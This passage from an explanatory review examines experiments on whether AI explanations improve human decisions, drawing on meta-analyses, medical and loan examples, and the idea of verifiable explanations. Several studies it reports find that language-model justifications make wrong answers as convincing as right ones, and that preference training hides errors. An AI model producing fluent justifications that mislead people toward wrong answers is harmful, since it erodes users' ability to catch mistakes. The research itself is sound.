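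Some participants also saw the AI's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. They switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. People without this information switched at about the same rate whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The confidence scores therefore improved trust calibration, which Zhang and colleagues measured by behaviour instead of a questionnaire, but they did not improve accuracy. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so a person who rightly doubted the AI usually had no better answer. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already.

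A follow-up experiment replaced the confidence score with a feature attribution, drawn as bars. The nine people who saw it switched to the AI's prediction at a fairly constant rate, whatever the AI's confidence, and were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. When the AI was uncertain, the bars pointing towards a high income and those pointing towards a low one nearly cancelled out, but readers had to add them up to notice. Zhang and colleagues think people may instead have checked whether the longest bar made sense, and marital status often looked like a sensible reason whether or not the AI was sure. This account is plausible, but nine people are far too few to rule out a useful effect.

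Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer law school admission questions. They chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so an explanation had to improve on a recommendation with a confidence score, which is harder than improving on a recommendation alone.

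On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words behind its answer scored 88 per cent. The pattern was similar on the other tasks. Every group with AI help beat both the AI and unaided people, but no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone. Explanations prepared by a person did no better. On the beer reviews and law questions, highlighting words or giving arguments for the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

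### How large the average effect is

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. Every study scored decisions as right or wrong and gave each participant only one kind of support, so practice with one kind could not affect results with another. The comparison of explained AI advice with no AI covered about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with unexplained advice covered about 7,700.

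Results from apartment prices, hotel reviews and x-rays are not on the same scale. A meta-analysis therefore often uses the **standardised mean difference**, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores around the average:

$$\text{Standardised mean difference} = \frac{\text{average with explanation} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

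A value of 0 means that the groups did equally well, and a value of 1 means that they differed by one standard deviation.

| Comparison in Haag's analysis | Standardised mean difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| Explained advice against no AI | 0.52 | Yes |
| **Explained against unexplained advice, all studies** | **0.09** | **Yes** |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
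| Studies with some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | Yes |
| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | No |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | No |

*All rows below the first compare explained with unexplained advice.*

Suppose loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.09 would raise average accuracy by 0.9 points, or nine more correct decisions in every 1,000. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen officer with explanations would then be more accurate than one without them about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect. The effect of 0.52 would raise average accuracy by 5.2 points.

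Even a gain of 0.9 percentage points could be worthwhile, since a bank that makes 100,000 lending decisions a year would get 900 more of them right. Whether the bank saves money depends on what the errors cost and how long the explanations take to read, but Haag analysed only accuracy.

An effect this small is very hard to detect in a single experiment. A study would need more than 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.09. With about 100 people per group, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the difference would have to be about 0.4 for the same chance of detection. With nine per group, as in the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, it would have to be about 1.4. These experiments found no benefit, but they could have missed a small one.

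The true average may be lower than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a tool from medical research, which covers, for instance, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random, dropped participants afterwards or reported only some of their results. The estimated benefit of explanations grew with the risk of bias, from 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk to 0.28 in those with the highest. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The comparison with no AI does not have this problem, since the studies with the lowest risk reported a larger benefit than the others.

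The 95 per cent confidence interval for the figure of 0.05 runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so the soundest studies are compatible with slight harm, no effect or a benefit somewhat larger than the overall average. They make a large average benefit unlikely, at least for tasks and explanations like these. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, from 2022, also found a small effect that was not significant. It covered only nine articles, but the newer meta-analysis covers three times as many and has a similar result.

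The differences between the types were far from significant, and the estimate for feature attributions falls well inside the confidence interval for counterfactuals, −0.26 to 0.21. The table therefore does not show that attributions work and counterfactuals do not. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. For example, a counterfactual might suit someone exploring what could change but only slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. The meta-analysis did not test this idea.

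Most of these studies are consistent with a small effect, although the average alone could also result from large benefits in some studies and harm in others. About half of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce, but most of that excess came from a few unusual results. Without the five most extreme results, the average was 0.10 and little unexplained variation remained.

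Some of the "unexplained" groups saw a confidence score and others saw only a recommendation. The figure of 0.09 therefore combines the harder test that Bansal and colleagues used, in which explanations must improve on a confidence score, with an easier one.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A small improvement could still matter if people and the AI together did better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

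People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The gain over people alone may be an overestimate, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies reporting such gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the people and the AI.

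The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment that they describe, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
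| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the reason may be that the more the AI outperforms the person, the fewer cases there are that only the person gets right, and the more correct advice the person can reject by mistake. Two thirds of the 370 results came from settings where the AI was better, which lowered the average. The choice of tasks also lowered it, because most experiments asked people to choose an answer or give a number, and the combination of person and AI showed a loss on those tasks. The few experiments that asked people to create something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, which was not significant.

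Explanations made no detectable difference to how well people and AI performed together compared with the better of the two alone. The combination fell short of the better one by 0.25 in the results with explanations and by 0.21 in those without. Its gains over people alone were also nearly identical, at 0.62 and 0.65. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on the type of task, the relative abilities of people and AI, and how they divide the work.

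That advice relies heavily on a comparison between different studies. Researchers who added explanations may have chosen harder tasks or stronger AIs, which could hide a benefit or create a false one. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not record whether participants received outcome feedback, which a later re-analysis of their data took into account. Haag compared people with and without explanations within the same experiment, which better isolates the explanation's effect. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues are also better evidence on complementarity, because they made it achievable and then varied the explanation. The findings from all three agree, so the conclusion that explanations rarely produce complementarity looks sound even though the comparison between studies is weak.

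### Whether the experiments gave people enough to go on

Explanations may improve decisions so little because the experiments leave people unsure what a good decision would be. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can blame people for a poor decision only if a perfectly rational person could have identified the best decision from the information provided. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, and only 10 of those 39 met this standard in at least one condition.

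Participants need to know how the researcher will score their decisions. They also need some idea of how the information on the screen relates to the outcome, for instance from past cases that show the AI's predictions and the correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be late. To make the best choice, they need to know how bad it is to book a late flight compared with passing up a punctual one, how often flights are late, and how much to trust the prediction.

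The same problem arises with a loan. Suppose, as before, that a good loan earns the bank £3,000 and a default costs £10,000. If the probability of default is $p$, an officer who wants to maximise profit should approve the loan when

$$3{,}000(1-p) > 10{,}000p,$$

which means when $p$ is below about 23 per cent. An officer who wants to be right as often as possible should approve it whenever $p$ is below 50 per cent. Two officers could read the same explanation, both conclude that the risk is 35 per cent, and make opposite decisions. If the researcher never told them which goal to pursue, neither has made a mistake.

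Like Guo and colleagues, Hullman and colleagues would judge the officer by the expected result, not by what later happened to the borrower.

Vague instructions weaken claims that people "over-relied" on an AI or ignored useful information more than they weaken comparisons between explained and unexplained advice. If participants are randomly assigned to see explanations or not, and both groups get the same vague instructions, the comparison still measures the effect of explanations under those conditions. But vague instructions can make the measured effect smaller. When participants guess differently about what the researcher wants, their scores vary more, so the same gain in accuracy becomes a smaller standardised difference.

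How participants were paid also matters. Zhang et al. and Bansal et al. paid for correct answers, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. paid a flat fee in at least the first three of their experiments, so participants earned nothing extra by working through a formula with eight weights. A loan officer with a clear target and a reason to meet it might get more from an explanation than these participants did, but the criticism is not evidence that this happens.

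### Why reviews that count successes look more favourable

Reviews of clinical studies can give a much more encouraging impression. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 34 studies that directly measured the effect on clinicians' decisions. They classed 23 (68 per cent) as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative.

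Much of the difference from Haag's result may come from the choice of comparison. Ud Din and colleagues counted studies that compared explanations with no explanation together with studies that compared them with no AI. In one study they cite as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map added.

| What the neurosurgeons had | Accuracy |
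|---|---:|
| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction and heat map | 88.5% |

The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6.0 percentage points gained. The remaining 0.8 was not significant, and practice could explain some of it because the heat map always came last. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed in response to the heat map, 31 per cent were changed to a wrong answer. The study is positive evidence for AI assistance, but its result for explanations agrees with Haag's small average.

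Counting also ignores the size of each effect and of each study. A large gain among four doctors counts as much as a tiny gain among a hundred. Of the 51 studies in the review, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 per cent at high risk of bias. They considered pooling the results but decided the studies were too different.

The more rigorous studies were less encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer were less accurate when given more detailed explanations than when given the simplest form of AI advice. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heat maps improve clinicians' opinions of an AI more reliably than they improve diagnoses.

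They are more hopeful about explanations that use examples or counterfactuals. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 people preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map and reported more trust in the AI. But the participants were not experts, and because every group saw some kind of explanation, the experiment cannot show whether any explanation improved decisions compared with unexplained advice.

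Some reviews assess trust rather than decision quality. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies and found that explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three and had varying effects in two. The evidence behind the five positive results is thin. One was a survey of 295 physicians’ attitudes and another relied partly on asking pathologists whether explanations had raised their trust, and neither shows that explanations led to better diagnoses.

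One of the three studies without an effect on trust found better decisions. Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians advice about chest x-rays, with or without marks on the image to explain the advice. The non-radiologists diagnosed more accurately when they saw the marks, although their confidence in their diagnoses hardly changed. Because Rosenbacke and colleagues were counting effects on trust, they recorded the study as "no effect".

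## How explanations make both right and wrong advice more convincing

A small average effect can hide a benefit when the AI is right and a harm when it is wrong, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. One account of why this happens, aimed mainly at language models, runs as follows:

1. People treat a good explanation as a sign that the answer is correct.
2. Language models write equally good explanations for right and wrong answers.
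3. Explanations therefore make people rely on the AI more in both cases.

Suppose the bank's language model recommends approving a loan that will end in default. It can still produce a sensible paragraph about the applicant's steady job and rising income, and an officer who takes that paragraph as evidence that the recommendation is sound will be more likely to approve the loan. Explanations may still improve accuracy overall, since following an AI that is usually right will usually help.

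### Whether people take a good explanation as a sign of a right answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers expected the problems to be too hard for the participants. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a rationale arguing for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

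People who saw the trace accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found it helpful for understanding the AI and 36 per cent when they did not. The published figures imply that the AI was right about 55 per cent of the time when people found the trace helpful and 44 per cent when they did not. Finding the trace helpful was only weakly linked to the answer being right, yet people treated it as strong evidence. But they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

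In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest x-rays with an AI's help. Factually correct explanations misled them into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong, and explanations with many mistakes made them less accurate when its advice was right. The quality of the explanation influenced them even when it didn't match the quality of the advice.

A more direct test is to keep the prediction the same and vary how persuasive its explanation is. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive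 or extremely persuasive. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to raise reliance and lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. When the explanation was extremely persuasive, reliance tapered off and people took much longer to decide. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

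The extreme explanations used exaggerated language, which may have put readers off. A plain reason seems to be enough to make people follow the AI more, and stronger wording does not increase the effect.

### Whether wrong answers come with equally good explanations

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model's justifications help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A rater judges each answer twice, first without the justification and then with it. The answers are divided into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the rater's first judgement was correct. The score is the rater's accuracy on the second judgement, averaged over the four groups with equal weight. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing, however accurate the model is.

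Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters had more trouble with their wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also followed one small model through its training. On school arithmetic, raters who saw the justifications caught 72 per cent of the wrong answers they had otherwise missed. After the developers trained the model on people's preferences between answers, the share fell to 60 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes every answer more fluent and so removes the awkwardness that used to reveal errors.

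The raters in these tests were language models. In a check with 19 undergraduates and 40 maths problems, the students judged 83.6 per cent of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9 per cent with one. The study was too small to establish that justifications do harm, but it showed no sign of a benefit.

Even so, calling the explanations "equally good" is too strong. Three small models scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on maths and between 0.62 and 0.69 on factual questions, well above guessing, although raters may have worked out some of the answers for themselves. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared the words in explanations with the words that a simpler, transparent classifier relied on. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more evidence against the prediction than explanations of right ones. For example, a careful loan officer might notice that an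 explanation for approving a loan repeatedly mentions missed payments.

People may not notice such signs. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students rated the correctness of a language model's feedback 4.3 on average when it was correct and 4.0 when it was not. With only 27 correct and 9 incorrect cases, the study could easily have missed a real difference. A weaker, safer version of the second premise is that explanations of wrong answers are often somewhat worse, but not by enough for readers to catch them reliably.

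### What explanations did to medical students' decisions

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested the argument's conclusion on 257 students at a large Chinese teaching hospital. Each student chose between five medicines for each of 15 patients described in exam questions, making 3,855 decisions in all. The advice came from GPT-4o and was right 73 per cent of the time. The students averaged 62 per cent on ten similar questions without help, and the researchers told them that the AI was more than 70 per cent accurate.

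The experiment had a two-by-two design. Students either saw an explanation or did not, and they saw either a single recommendation or the AI's top two options with probabilities, such as 70 per cent for atorvastatin and 30 per cent for fenofibrate.

Students divided 100 percentage points between the five medicines according to how likely each was to be correct, once before the advice and once after. The closer their points were to the right answer, the more the researchers paid them and gave to a patient charity. "Accuracy" in the results therefore means the probability a student assigned to the right medicine, not the share of correct prescriptions.

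| AI's advice | Student's first choice | Accuracy after unexplained advice | Accuracy after explained advice |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| **Right** | **All students** | **87.4%** | **93.7%** |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| **Wrong** | **All students** | **14.3%** | **9.4%** |
| Wrong | Right | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right (95 per cent confidence interval 4.9 to 7.7) and subtracted 4.9 points when it was wrong (1.8 to 8.0). Nearly all the gain came from students who had first chosen the wrong medicine, and most of the loss came from students who had first chosen the right one.

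Unexplained advice was already very influential. Students who had favoured the right medicine placed only 35.7 per cent on it after the AI recommended another without giving a reason. Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have had to be to justify each change of mind. When the explained advice was right, students behaved as if the AI were 88 per cent accurate, which the researchers highlight as 15 points too high. But the figure for unexplained advice was 84 per cent, so the explanation accounts for only about 4 of the 15 points.

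Explanations also made students more certain. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by squaring each of a student's five probabilities and adding the squares, which gives 0.2 for an even split and 1 for complete confidence in one medicine. When the AI was wrong, certainty rose from 0.84 to 0.89. A doctor who is wrongly confident may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague, though the experiment offered neither option.

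### The persuasiveness weight

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a small change to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that a student gives the recommended medicine before seeing the advice, $\mu$ the AI's accuracy and $n$ the number of options. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the wrong options, the student's new probability should be

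$$\frac{p\mu}{p\mu + (1-p)\dfrac{1-\mu}{n-1}}.$$

An explanation multiplies $p\mu$ by a persuasiveness weight, $\exp(\lambda q)$, in both the numerator and the denominator. Here $q$ is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the student responds to good explanations. If $\lambda = 1$ and $q = 0.69$, the weight is about 2, so the student treats the advice as about twice as strong evidence as it is.

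Suppose a student assigns a 60 per cent probability to medicine A and 10 per cent to each of the other four. The AI, which is 73 per cent accurate, recommends B.

| | Before advice | After unexplained advice | After explained advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine A | 60.0% | 30.3% | 19.6% |
| Medicine B | 10.0% | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| The other three together | 30.0% | 15.1% | 9.8% |

The explanation has improved the student's accuracy by 16.0 points if B is right and reduced it by 10.7 points if A is right. The student has made the same update in both cases, because the weight does not depend on whether the AI is right.

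Khanna and colleagues assume that explanations seem equally good, on average, for right and wrong advice, but they did not measure how good the explanations seemed. Their results would also be consistent with the explanations for wrong advice being slightly worse and the students not noticing.

The study also reports that explanations increased the shift towards the AI's choice by 7.7 points when the AI was wrong but only 2.3 points when it was right, and concludes that explanations impaired students' ability to tell good advice from bad. However, students probably agreed with the AI more often to begin with when it was right, which would have left less room for their choices to shift. This may account for the difference.

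### Who lost most, and whether probabilities helped

Khanna and colleagues divided students by how accurate and how confident they were before seeing the advice, using the median as the cut-off for each.

| Students before advice | Effect when AI was right | Effect when AI was wrong | Net effect, rounded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More accurate, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2 |
| More accurate, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −1 |
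| Less accurate, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +10 |
| Less accurate, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +3 |

*Effects of explanations in percentage points. The net effect assumes an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time.*

The students who gained most were confident and often wrong, while those who lost most when the AI erred were accurate but unsure of themselves. These accurate students could lose more because they still placed 22.4 per cent on the right medicine after unexplained wrong advice, compared with about 10 per cent among the less accurate students. When Khanna and colleagues split the students into quarters by accuracy, the loss from explained wrong advice was 2.6 points in the lowest quarter and 10.0 in the highest.

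These comparisons are exploratory, and the net loss of 1 point could easily be due to chance. The larger pattern is still plausible, and it would be a problem for a bank that keeps people in the process to catch the AI's mistakes, because explanations could improve the work of its weakest officers while weakening the independent judgement of its best ones.

Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating probabilities, such as "70 per cent B, 30 per cent A", made matters worse, although disclosing doubt in this way might be expected to protect people.

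| | Single recommendation, unexplained | Single recommendation, explained | Probabilities, unexplained | Probabilities, explained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI right | 89.0% | 95.6% | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| AI wrong | 10.4% | 7.3% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the advice was wrong, explaining it lowered students' performance by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that the probabilities would otherwise have left. But the difference between the two drops is 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

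When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities and an explanation were still more accurate, at 11.6 per cent, than students who saw a single recommendation, with or without an explanation. Showing probabilities protected students somewhat from wrong advice but lowered their accuracy when the AI was right. Adding an explanation removed much of that protection.

### Whether the gain outweighs the loss

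Khanna and colleagues call their result a paradox, but on balance the explanations helped. The AI was right in 73 per cent of cases and wrong in 27 per cent, so the net effect in percentage points was

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3.$$

If the two effects stayed the same for an AI of accuracy $a$, the net effect of explanations on decision accuracy would be $6.3a - 4.9(1-a)$. This is zero when $a = 4.9/11.2$, or about 44 per cent, so explanations would lower decision accuracy only if the AI were right less often than that.

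If the AI were right 50 per cent of the time, the net gain would be just 0.7 points. Several experiments, including those by Schemmer and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, made the AI wrong half the time to collect enough errors. If the effects in Khanna's experiment are typical, such studies will understate how much explanations improve the average decision when the AI is more accurate.

Both effects would probably change as the AI became more accurate. People who know that an AI is right 95 per cent of the time may almost always follow it, so an explanation could hardly make them follow it more often. Zhu and colleagues' findings also suggest that a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

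Explanations can improve accuracy and still do more harm than good if the mistakes they cause cost more than the ones they prevent. They add about 4.6 points to accuracy when the advice is right and remove about 1.3 when it is wrong, so the benefit disappears if a mistake after wrong advice costs about 3.5 times as much as a mistake after right advice. In the lending example, a default costs £10,000 and turning away a good borrower costs £3,000, a ratio of 3.3. If all the mistakes that explanations caused were defaults, and all the ones they prevented were good borrowers turned away, the bank would gain only about £6 per decision.

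The paper estimates that explaining every AI-assisted diagnosis would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and that explaining advice only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. Neither figure is a usable guide to policy. The first extrapolates from students answering exam questions to 500 million real diagnoses and assumes that each error costs $11,000, but the stated formula gives about $181 billion, a hundred times as much. The second also appears to credit all doctors with a gain that only half of them would receive.

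### Trust in the AI's competence and a shift of responsibility

People may follow explained advice for reasons other than the quality of the argument. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half the participants saw a SHAP feature attribution with the AI's answer. The original model was 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it wrong in half the cases. Participants never learned how well they were doing.

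On average, people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one about once. Afterwards, the researchers asked them how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

People who found the AI more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and people who rated it higher on either quality gave up more right answers. Among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, however, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer. In the statistical model, the indirect effects through competence and responsibility add up to 0.43 and the direct effect is −0.26, for a total effect of 0.17. Seeing how a recommendation was produced may help an officer notice a mistake but also make the officer feel less need to look for one.

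The evidence that explanations cause this is weak. Matschak and colleagues randomised only who saw the attribution, and the correlation between seeing it and giving up right answers was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. The stronger links are between questionnaire answers and behaviour, but people filled in the questionnaire after the task. Those who had followed the AI may have justified doing so by deciding that it was competent or that it was responsible for the result.

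### Experiments with little or no loss on wrong advice

The results from Palod and colleagues fit the persuasion argument less well than their paper suggests. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales increase acceptance regardless of correctness, but most of the increase was for right answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
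|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so a harm of several points could have gone undetected. But if the traces had been equally convincing for right and wrong answers, acceptance of both should have risen. The arguments for and against had the best result on wrong answers, though that difference could also be due to chance.

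*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a larger experiment with a similar pattern. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw only an overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. Adding written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, and did not measurably reduce how often they rejected wrong advice.

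This counts against the idea that a gain on right advice always comes with an equal loss on wrong advice. There could still be a loss, because the confidence interval extends to a drop of about eight points in correct overrides, which is larger than the loss Khanna and colleagues found. The effect of explanations on following the AI also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

The separate verdicts had a clearer drawback. When the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, showing people this raised the share of right advice they followed from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut correct overrides from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. People took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its two verdicts agreed or not. Showing people that the verdicts disagreed changed almost nothing.

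*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the strongest contrary result, from a study using law school admission questions. With a language model's explanations, people agreed with 89.2 per cent of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5 per cent when they saw only its answer. They also corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 27.5 per cent, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. Explanations written by experts helped much less, so fluent text from a language model is not always worse for the reader.

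People still missed more than half of the AI's errors, but they became better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A persuasiveness weight that ignores correctness cannot produce both improvements. The type of task may matter here, because the passage in a law school question contains everything a reader needs to test the AI's reasoning, whereas a student checking a prescription for an unfamiliar drug has only the explanation.

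## When an explanation lets people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people check whether the AI's answer is correct. Fok and Weld think that showing how the model works matters much less for a single decision.

### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI states whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a route may mean trying many dead ends, while the time to check one depends only on its length. Fok and Weld compare this to the NP-complete problems of computer science, which probably take very long to solve in general, although anyone can check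 a proposed solution quickly.

Suppose that a person can check every answer perfectly, accepts the right ones and solves the remaining cases alone. The share of correct decisions is then

$$a + (1-a)h,$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $h$ is the person's accuracy on the cases that the AI gets wrong. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI labels images correctly only 10 per cent of the time. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time would still reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent, with its help. In practice $h$ may be lower than the person's usual accuracy, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. In the example of 100 loans, perfect checking would achieve the maximum of 90 correct decisions, instead of the 80 made with explained advice.

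A successful check can help people accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which persuasion alone does not do.

Whether an explanation can be checked also depends on the reader. Fok and Weld draw on research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos into when one member of a group can convince the others of a correct answer. The group must share a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to use it. Members who could not find the answer themselves must know enough to recognise that it is correct, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A pharmacist might check a paragraph about a drug interaction in seconds, while a student who has never heard of the drug can only judge whether it sounds right.

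### Four explanations compared

| Explanation | What the reader can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Route drawn through a maze | Whether the route crosses a wall | If it does, whether another route exists |
| Passage cited for a factual answer | Whether the passage contains the answer | Whether the source is right |
| Heat map on an x-ray | Whether the model responded to a sensible part of the image | Whether the diagnosis is right |
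| Reasons for predicting a loan default | Whether the facts and arithmetic match the file | Whether the applicant will repay |

Even in the maze example, a valid route proves that the answer is "yes", but if the route is invalid, the answer could still be "yes". How much a route proves also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to its chosen exit does little to show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, but they have not tested this.

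Highlighted text lets people check an AI's answer when it contains enough to settle the question. To check where Albert Einstein was born, a reader needs only a passage from a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm. Highlights are much less useful for checking whether a film review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI highlights praise for the special effects but misses the reviewer's conclusion that the film was terrible.

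A heat map can expose an obvious fault, such as a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such clear cases are rare, because a heat map can highlight the right area even when the diagnosis is wrong. A model can also reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason, and a doctor who notices the bad reason may reject the diagnosis. Even a doctor who avoids this mistake has to read the scan from the beginning.

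A loan officer can check the facts in an explanation, such as whether £14,000 of debt is 47 per cent of a £30,000 income and whether the applicant's record shows two missed payments. These checks could catch a recommendation based on the bank's own clerical error, but they cannot establish that the applicant will default. Two applicants with identical files may get the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other does not. No explanation based on the files could distinguish them. The officer has to wait for the outcome to check the forecast itself.

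Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from published experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. People and AI together did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone.

The pattern depends on how Fok and Weld classified the explanations, which they did after the results were published. They classified the explanations of law school questions in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues as not allowing people to check the answer. The later law school study, in which explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, could lead someone to classify a similar task the other way. A better test would vary how hard an explanation is to check and measure whether people's decisions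 change.

### When people bother to check

People may be able to check an answer and still not do it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking, or of doing the task themselves, against what they would gain. On this account, people often choose to over-rely on AI to save effort, and they will do so less often if checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

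In a simplified form, assuming that a check catches every error, a person should check when

$$c < (1-a)L,$$

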